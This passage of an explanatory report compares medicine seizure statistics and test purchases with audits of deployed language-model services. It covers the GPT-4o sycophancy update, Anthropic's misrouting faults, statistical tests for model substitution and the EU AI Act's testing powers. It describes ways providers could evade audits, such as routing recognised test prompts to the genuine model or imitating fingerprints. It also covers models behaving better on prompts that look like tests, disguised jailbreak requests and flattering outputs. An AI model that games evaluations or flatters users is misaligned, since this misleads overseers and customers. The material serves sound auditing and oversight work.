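| Countries | 30 | 30 |
| Tablets and pills | Over 4.6 million | 3.2 million |
| Vials and ampoules | 174,968 | Over 916,000 |
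| Value | Over €11.1 million | About €33 million |

Between 2024 and 2025, the number of tablets seized fell by about 30%, but the total value of seizures tripled and the number of vials and ampoules rose fivefold. The rise in vials and ampoules could reflect growing demand for injections, but a few large seizures could also produce it. Wahl reports in *Results of Operation Shield III against Illicit Medicine Trafficking and Doping Substances* that the operation's third edition, in 2022, seized goods worth over €40 million. The value seized therefore fell by almost three-quarters between 2022 and 2024 before tripling, and Europe's illegal trade is unlikely to have changed that much.

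Seizures depend on enforcement as well as supply:

pills seized = pills shipped × share that officers check × share of those that they retain

Suppose sellers ship 10 million pills, and officers check 5% and seize 80% of what they check, or 400,000 pills. The next year sellers ship only 8 million, but officers check 10% and again seize 80% of what they check. Seizures rise by 60%, to 640,000, even though the trade has fallen by a fifth.

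Operation Pangea, the campaign against online sales, grew from eight participating countries in 2008 to 123 in 2017, according to the OECD. The added countries could have raised its totals over those years even if the trade did not grow.

The share of packages that officers retain depends partly on the law. People in Switzerland may not import more than one month's supply of a medicine, according to Swissmedic's *Guideline on medicines and the Internet*. In a 2026 campaign on peptides, Swiss authorities checked 46 packages and retained 23, according to Walder Wyss' *Swissmedic* (2026). They had to release the other 23 because the quantities were within the legal limits, and warned the recipients that they would use the products at their own risk. The released packages do not count as seizures, although nobody had shown that their contents were safe. If Switzerland lowered its limit, seizures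 would rise even if the number of parcels stayed the same.

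## What this suggests for checking AI systems already in use

A company that releases a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, first tests one version of it in one setting. Customers then use a larger service, which runs the model on particular chips with a system prompt (standing instructions that the user doesn't see), settings that control how it picks its words, and often filters on its inputs and outputs. The company can change any of these at any time, and another company that sells access to the same model may set all of them differently.

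*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) points out that regulators who assess a model once tend to assume the service will keep running the same model, and users have no practical way to check. Medicines regulators make a similar assumption about later batches, but companies must declare changes, and a control laboratory can buy a pack and test it.

### Two faults that reached users

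On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated tests of maths, coding, chat and personality, and safety tests that dealt mostly with malicious users. Experienced staff chatted with the model, and a small number of users tried it in an A/B test, which gives different groups different versions and compares their reactions. The automated tests looked good and the users seemed to like the update, but none of the tests measured flattery. Some expert testers said that the behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched anyway because the other results were positive.

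The A/B test was poorly suited to detecting this fault because people often enjoy being agreed with. The update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training signals. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the signal that had limited flattery.

OpenAI watched early use and user feedback, and by Sunday 27 April it could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and began to restore the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* gives ChatGPT's audience as 500 million people a week, but not the number who used the faulty version. An outside laboratory that only repeated OpenAI's tests would have passed the update, just as a medicines laboratory that tested only for the impurities listed in a tablet's specification would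 pass a tablet containing a different one.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, took longer to find its problem. The company's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the systems that run the models. The first began on 5 August 2025, when 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model went to servers set up for much longer texts. Engineers introduced two more faults on 25 and 26 August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into computer code, and the other could drop the most probable next word from the list of candidates. On 29 August a routine change to how Anthropic spread work across its servers made the first fault far more common, and at its peak 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in an hour went to the wrong servers.

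Anthropic had relied on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), safety evaluations, spot checks and trial releases to small groups, which did not reveal the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Users began to complain in early August, but their complaints looked like normal variation in feedback, and Anthropic opened an investigation only late in the month. It deployed a fix for the routing on 4 September, 30 days after the fault began. Anthropic marked the incident as resolved on 17 September on its status page, *Model output quality* (2025).

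The model had not changed, so an evaluator with a perfect copy of Sonnet 4 would have found nothing wrong, much as a chemist who tests packs straight from the factory can't find damage from transport. The share of misrouted requests also depended on where customers bought access, peaking at 0.18% on Amazon's platform and staying below 0.0004% on Google's.

In early August, when the rate was 0.8%, a tester who sent 100 requests would have had a 55% chance (1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰) of at least one reaching the wrong server, if the requests were independent. But Anthropic's routing was "sticky", so once a user's request reached the wrong server, follow-up requests were likely to go there too. A hundred requests in one conversation would have been closer to one sample than to a hundred, and the tester would have done better to open many separate sessions.

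Anthropic said afterwards that it would run quality tests continuously on its live systems. That should catch more faults of this kind, although the company would still be checking itself. Both accounts come from the companies, and both describe faults that users could notice, such as flattery and stray Thai characters, which are as hard to miss as the insulin in the false Ozempic pens. But a small rise in wrong answers about drug doses might produce no complaints.

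### Comparing a service with the model it names

Many companies sell access to the same models. Some models are open-weight, meaning the developer has published the billions of numbers that make up the model, so anyone with enough computing power can run it. Other companies resell access to closed models such as GPT-5. In either case the customer sees only text, and the seller can save money by running a smaller model or by "quantising" the right one, which stores each number with fewer digits and slightly changes the answers.

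Checking whether a service runs the model it names is a form of authenticity testing, so the tester needs a genuine sample for comparison. If the model is open-weight, the tester can download the published version and run it. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a statistical test for this purpose, which later researchers still use as a standard of comparison.

The tester can't simply compare one answer with another. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and usually picks each one at random from a list of weighted candidates, so the same question gets different answers. The tester therefore collects many answers from the reference model and many from the service, and asks whether both sets could have come from the same source:

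distance = average match within the reference + average match within the service − 2 × average match between the two

The match between two answers is the number of positions at which they have the same token. Suppose every answer is a single word, and the reference gives "red" 70% of the time and "blue" 30%, while the service gives each word half the time. Two reference answers match with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. Two service answers match with probability 0.5, and a reference answer matches a service answer with probability 0.5. The distance is the sum of the first two probabilities minus twice the third, or 0.58 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.08. If the service also gave "red" 70% of the time, the distance would be zero.

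Samples always differ a little by chance, so the tester mixes all the answers together, splits them at random into two new groups and recalculates the distance, perhaps a thousand times. If the original distance is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the tester concludes that the service differs from the reference. A service that matches the reference therefore has a 5% chance of failing.

In simulations, Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts with an average of ten answers each. The test detected quantised and watermarked models with a median success rate of 77.4%. It nearly always detected a completely different model but was less reliable with closely related ones. It distinguished an 8-billion-parameter model in Meta's open-weight Llama family from its successor 76% of the time.

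"Model Equality Testing" reports audits of 31 services from nine companies that sold access to Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave outputs that differed from those of Meta's published versions. Each audit cost less than a dollar, far less than chromatography, so repeated testing is realistic.

The test shows whether a service differs from one reference but not why, so 11 failures out of 31 do not prove that 11 sellers cheated. For example, Perplexity's version of one model was as far from Meta's as a different company's model would be, but its answers were also unusually similar to one another, which a change of settings could explain. One of the three researchers is a co-founder of Together AI, whose services passed every test. The paper discloses this and states that no provider saw the results before publication.

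### Compressed and partly replaced models

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, looked for ways a dishonest provider could pass checks. They trained programs to recognise a model by its writing style, a method that had separated different models with about 98% accuracy. When they used the programs to tell original models from quantised copies, accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than chance.

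Asking the model what it is did not work well either. The models could name their family and developer but gave unreliable answers about their size and quantisation. A provider can also write "You are LLaMA" into the system prompt, and most models will then usually answer that they are Llama, so the answer, like the name on a medicine box, is weak evidence of what is inside.

The comparison of distributions also had trouble with small changes. Gao and colleagues had found that it worked well against most forms of quantisation, but on smaller models Cai and colleagues caught the quantised copy less than 20% of the time. On larger models the test worked, but it did no better than chance when the real model wrote 80% of the answers and the quantised copy wrote 20%. A provider who diverts every fifth request could save money with little risk of being caught.

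Some services return log probabilities with each answer, which show how likely a token was among the candidates, according to the probabilities the model assigned. These give stronger evidence than text because almost any change to the model changes them. But a provider can stop supplying them, and the values vary between chips and software versions even when the model is the same.

Cai and colleagues consider secure hardware the most robust solution. A protected area of the chip certifies which model and code it is running, so the customer has to trust the chip's maker instead of the provider. In their trial with 64 simultaneous requests, this reduced the server's output by less than 3%. Unlike the code on the Ozempic cartons, the certificate covers the contents. The main weakness of secure hardware is that the provider has to agree to use it.

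### Unofficial sellers

Some customers cannot buy from the official company because of price, payment methods or where they live. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 unofficial resellers whose addresses appeared in the code behind 187 academic papers. The operators of 15 of these resellers did not clearly identify themselves.

The researchers bought access to eight models from each of three sellers, which gave 24 combinations. They used a fingerprinting program that sends carefully chosen questions and compares the answers with a library of known models. Eleven of the 24 (46%) matched a model other than the one ordered. The table shows half of the results.

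| Model ordered | Closest match at seller A | Closest match at seller E | Closest match at seller H |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | GLM-4-9B | GPT-5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-7B |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | Gemini-2.5-flash | Gemini-2.5-flash | Gemini-2.5-flash |

GLM-4-9B is a small open-weight model, so a customer who paid for GPT-5 and got GLM-4-9B was badly cheated. Four of the eleven mismatches are harder to explain as fraud, because the closest match was a larger or newer model than the one ordered, such as GPT-4o in place of GPT-4o-mini. The seller may have redirected an old product name to a newer model, or the program may have confused two related models.

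To measure error rates, the researchers built three honest services and three dishonest ones. The fingerprint test wrongly flagged the honest services 3% of the time, which would produce fewer than one false alarm on average in 24 checks. It missed 5% of the substitutions. Comparing distributions had a similar false-alarm rate, 4.67%, but missed 18.67% of the substitutions. These tests were easier than testing services on the market because the researchers knew which models were involved.

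The last row of the table may be the most worrying. All three sellers' versions of Gemini-2.5-flash matched the right model's fingerprint, yet they scored only about 37% on a set of medical exam questions, compared with 84% for Google's own service. Either the fingerprint test missed a substitution or something else about the service lowered the accuracy. A customer who relies on the medical answers therefore needs to check their accuracy as well as the model's identity.

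The three sellers' answers also matched the official ones at almost the same rate, between 49.57% and 49.65%. This pattern suggests a common cause, perhaps a shared supplier, although the researchers could not establish one. Testing only one seller would not have revealed the pattern, just as opening one company's ampoules would not have shown that most companies' ampoules shed glass.

The 46% failure rate covers only three unofficial sellers. The researchers chose popular ones that sold all the model families they wanted to test, and they make no claim about the other 14.

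### False accusations

Honest providers rarely run a model in exactly the same way. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) compared 15 pairs of providers that sold the same model and found detectable differences in 14. They attributed these to quantisation and to differences in the low-level code that runs on the chips. If differences are this common among honest providers, finding one is poor evidence of fraud.

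System prompts cause the same problem. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave five otherwise genuine models the kind of instructions providers typically use, and the test from Gao and colleagues wrongly rejected them 67% of the time. If 10 of 100 services cheated and a test with that false-alarm rate caught all ten, it would also flag about 60 of the 90 honest services.

Wang and colleagues propose an alternative that identifies a model by the tools it chooses, so it does not depend on wording. Tools are other programs that many models can now operate, for instance to send an email or add an event to a calendar. The tester offers the model several tools that do the same job, asks it to schedule a meeting, and records which one it picks. A model's choices follow a stable pattern, which a system prompt seldom changes. With 20 such choices and 50 repeats of each, the test distinguished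 all 630 pairs of models in the study, and its false-alarm rate with added system prompts was 7%. That rate comes from only five models, however, and even if it holds, it would mean about six false accusations among the 90 honest services.

*API-TAIL* (2026), by the company TokenRhythm Technologies, deals with the problem by defining honest service more broadly. The tester runs the claimed model under 16 to 19 legitimate settings and sets the threshold so that none of them fails more than about 5% of the time. The tester then gives each answer from the service a score:

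z = (how surprising the answer is to the claimed model − how surprising its answers usually are) ÷ standard deviation

A provider's settings shift all the answers' scores together, so the method first corrects for any overall shift. If a substitute model writes a tenth of the answers, however, a few answers get very high scores, and the tester counts those above 3.

The researchers tested the method on 26 services that appeared honest, and it falsely flagged each one at most 6.9% of the time. They then made artificial mixtures in which another model wrote 10% of 200 answers. The table shows how often the method detected the mixing.

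| Claimed model | Model that wrote 10% of the answers | Short answers | Longer answers, provider's own settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another company | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Its predecessor, from an outside provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Its predecessor, from the developer's own service | 42% | 0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | A cheaper model from the same family | 89% | 100% |

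The third row shows that the method can miss most substitutions. It noticed only 7% of the time, even when the predecessor wrote a quarter of the longer answers. But two older tests, including the one from Gao and colleagues, detected none of the 10% mixtures in the main short-answer comparisons once the researchers adjusted them to tolerate the same range of honest settings. A tester who accepts more variation as legitimate gives a dishonest provider more room to cheat. Setting an impurity limit in a pharmacopoeia involves the same choice, but that limit is published and everyone uses it.

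Other methods have produced better results under narrower conditions. *KBF* (2026) fingerprints models by the limits of their factual knowledge and detected all 155 substitutions tested. It raised no false alarms in 16 cases without a substitution, but by the formula used for the olanzapine samples, that result is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 17%. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026), which covers 16 models, counts a false alarm only when the honest service uses the same settings as the reference. This excludes honest providers that use different settings, who are the most at risk of a false accusation.

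### Watching for changes

A tester can also compare a service's current answers with last month's. This requires neither the published model nor the company's help, so it works for closed models too.

Chauvin and colleagues used log probabilities to detect changes to the model behind a service. They sent the service the single letter "x", asked for one token in reply and recorded the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. These vary slightly between requests, so the researchers compared averages. In laboratory trials, the method could detect a single step of further training. At the prices they used, hourly checks for a year would cost about $0.14 per service, compared with $146 for the test from Gao and colleagues.

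The team monitored 189 services from ten providers every hour for more than four months and detected 37 likely changes. They found nine changes across 14 services at Fireworks, one of the providers, or about two a year per service. They did not try to identify the causes, which could include a new model, a safety fix or different chips. A change could make the answers better or worse.

The main limitation of checks that use log probabilities is that only 23% of the services reachable through OpenRouter, a large marketplace for model access, supply them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) avoids this by looking for prompts on which the model is almost evenly split between two replies, so that even a tiny change to the model can alter which reply is more likely. The method needs only the text of the replies and costs about a thirtieth as much as other text-based methods.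 The researchers tried it on 131 services from 34 providers.

Such monitoring could alert users to changes that nobody announced. OpenAI admits that it did not proactively announce the GPT-4o update because it expected the effect to be subtle. Chauvin and colleagues also mention Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. Altered system prompts reached its users on three occasions in 2025, and its maker, xAI, blamed two on rogue employees and one on a faulty update. A monitor with access to the same service would probably have detected the altered prompts within hours, but a person would still have had to read the answers to see what was wrong with them.

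### Buying access as an ordinary customer

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues did not contact the resellers during their audit, because the resellers might then have changed how their services behaved. For the same reason, a regulator who wants to know what customers receive should open an ordinary account and pay the ordinary price, as in a test purchase of medicines.

Testing through an ordinary customer account may not be enough to detect a substituted model. Cai and colleagues describe how a provider could compare incoming prompts with published test questions, send any that match to the genuine model, and send the rest to a cheaper one. It could also divert a smaller share of requests when someone repeats a prompt suspiciously often. A tablet forger can't adapt to testing in this way, because the tablets are already in the box when the chemist buys it.

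Some audits are easier to recognise than others. Zhang, Zhang and Qin repeatedly ask the service for random numbers, because each model has its own bias, but few real customers do that. They also cite work in which researchers trained a weaker model to imitate a stronger one's fingerprint. *API-TAIL* draws its prompts from real conversations, coding and maths, which should be harder to pick out. A regulator could also write new prompts for every round and spread them over many accounts and days. Denmark's medicines laboratory keeps changing its risk model for much the same reason.

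If training has left a model more careful with prompts that look like safety tests, its test results will be better than its everyday behaviour, even if the provider intends no deception. This is a more serious version of the problem with the European network's announced blind samples, because the laboratory's staff know that a sample is a test but cannot change what is in it.

Evaluators often ask for special access instead, such as an unfiltered or unreleased version. This is the right way to find out what a model could do without its safeguards, but evaluators are then testing a different product from the one customers use. The filters might block every dangerous answer found in the test, or a later update might introduce new faults. A test on a separate server would not have caught Anthropic's misrouted requests.

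### Who may test

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives public authorities some power to test AI systems. Under Article 92, the Commission may evaluate a general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, to investigate a risk on a European scale, or when a company's documents are not enough to judge whether the company complies with the law. It may request access through the normal software interface or other means, including the source code. The power has applied since 2 August 2026.

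This resembles an inspection after a complaint more than a planned survey. The Commission needs a reason to start, and a company that receives a request for access knows that a test is coming. The article does not require the Commission to test a set number of services each year or to publish how many passed. Without those totals, outsiders could not work out a failure rate, just as they cannot work one out from the pooled records of illegal medicines.

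The Act also provides for "Union AI testing support structures", which test AI systems for national authorities and advise them. They are the Act's closest equivalent to control laboratories. The Act applies Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 to AI systems, as distinct from the general-purpose models underneath them, so on paper an inspector of AI systems may have a clearer right under EU law to buy under a false name than an inspector of medicines. In the UK, the government's AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with the companies and has no legal power to demand access.

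A regulator with these powers could choose most of the services it tests by risk, using factors such as the number of users, earlier complaints and how often the service changes. It could pick the rest at random to learn how common faults are.

### Testing without a full specification

One fair objection is that a model has no equivalent of a medicine's specification. A blood-pressure tablet should contain 9.5 to 10.5 mg of its active ingredient, and a chemist anywhere in Europe can measure it against the same reference standard. No regulator has set a maximum for flattery or a minimum for accuracy on medical questions. A model's answers also vary by design. Cai and colleagues switched off the random choice of words and sent 100 questions to several services and to their own copies of the same models, but the two sets of answers never matched exactly.

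Closed models add another difficulty because only the developer has the original. A tester can use the official service as the reference for checking a reseller, as Wang and colleagues did with nine OpenAI models, but can compare the official service only with its own earlier outputs. A control laboratory, by contrast, can store genuine tablets and test them again years later.

The objection is strongest for general quality and much weaker for claims that the provider has already made. A service that advertises a particular model either runs it or doesn't, and one that promises a fixed version should not change without notice. Testing these claims requires an agreed range of honest settings. Providers could supply most of that by publishing their settings, the degree of quantisation and the date of each change, so that testers could compare each service with its provider's own description.

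A tester can check stated refusals in the same way. Suppose a company says its service refuses to help anyone make a nerve agent. The tester sends 300 differently worded requests and counts the answers that help. If none do, and the requests are a random sample of a defined set, the service probably helps with fewer than 1% of the requests in that set. People who want such help won't choose their wording at random, so the tester also has to try known tricks for getting round refusals.

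Harmfulness scores can vary greatly with how a request is disguised and who sells access to the model. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues disguised harmful requests by reversing the characters in each sentence. An automated judge gave Google's own Gemini-2.5-flash service a harmfulness score of 0.90, compared with about 0.67 for the unofficial versions. With a different disguise, one reseller's GPT-5-mini scored 0.04 and the official service scored 0.02. The result of a refusal test therefore applies only to the service tested.

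Flattery is harder to test because companies seldom commit to a particular level of it. Even so, a laboratory that had asked ChatGPT the same few hundred personal questions every week could have reported a sharp rise in agreement after 25 April 2025, although someone would still have had to decide how much agreement was too much.
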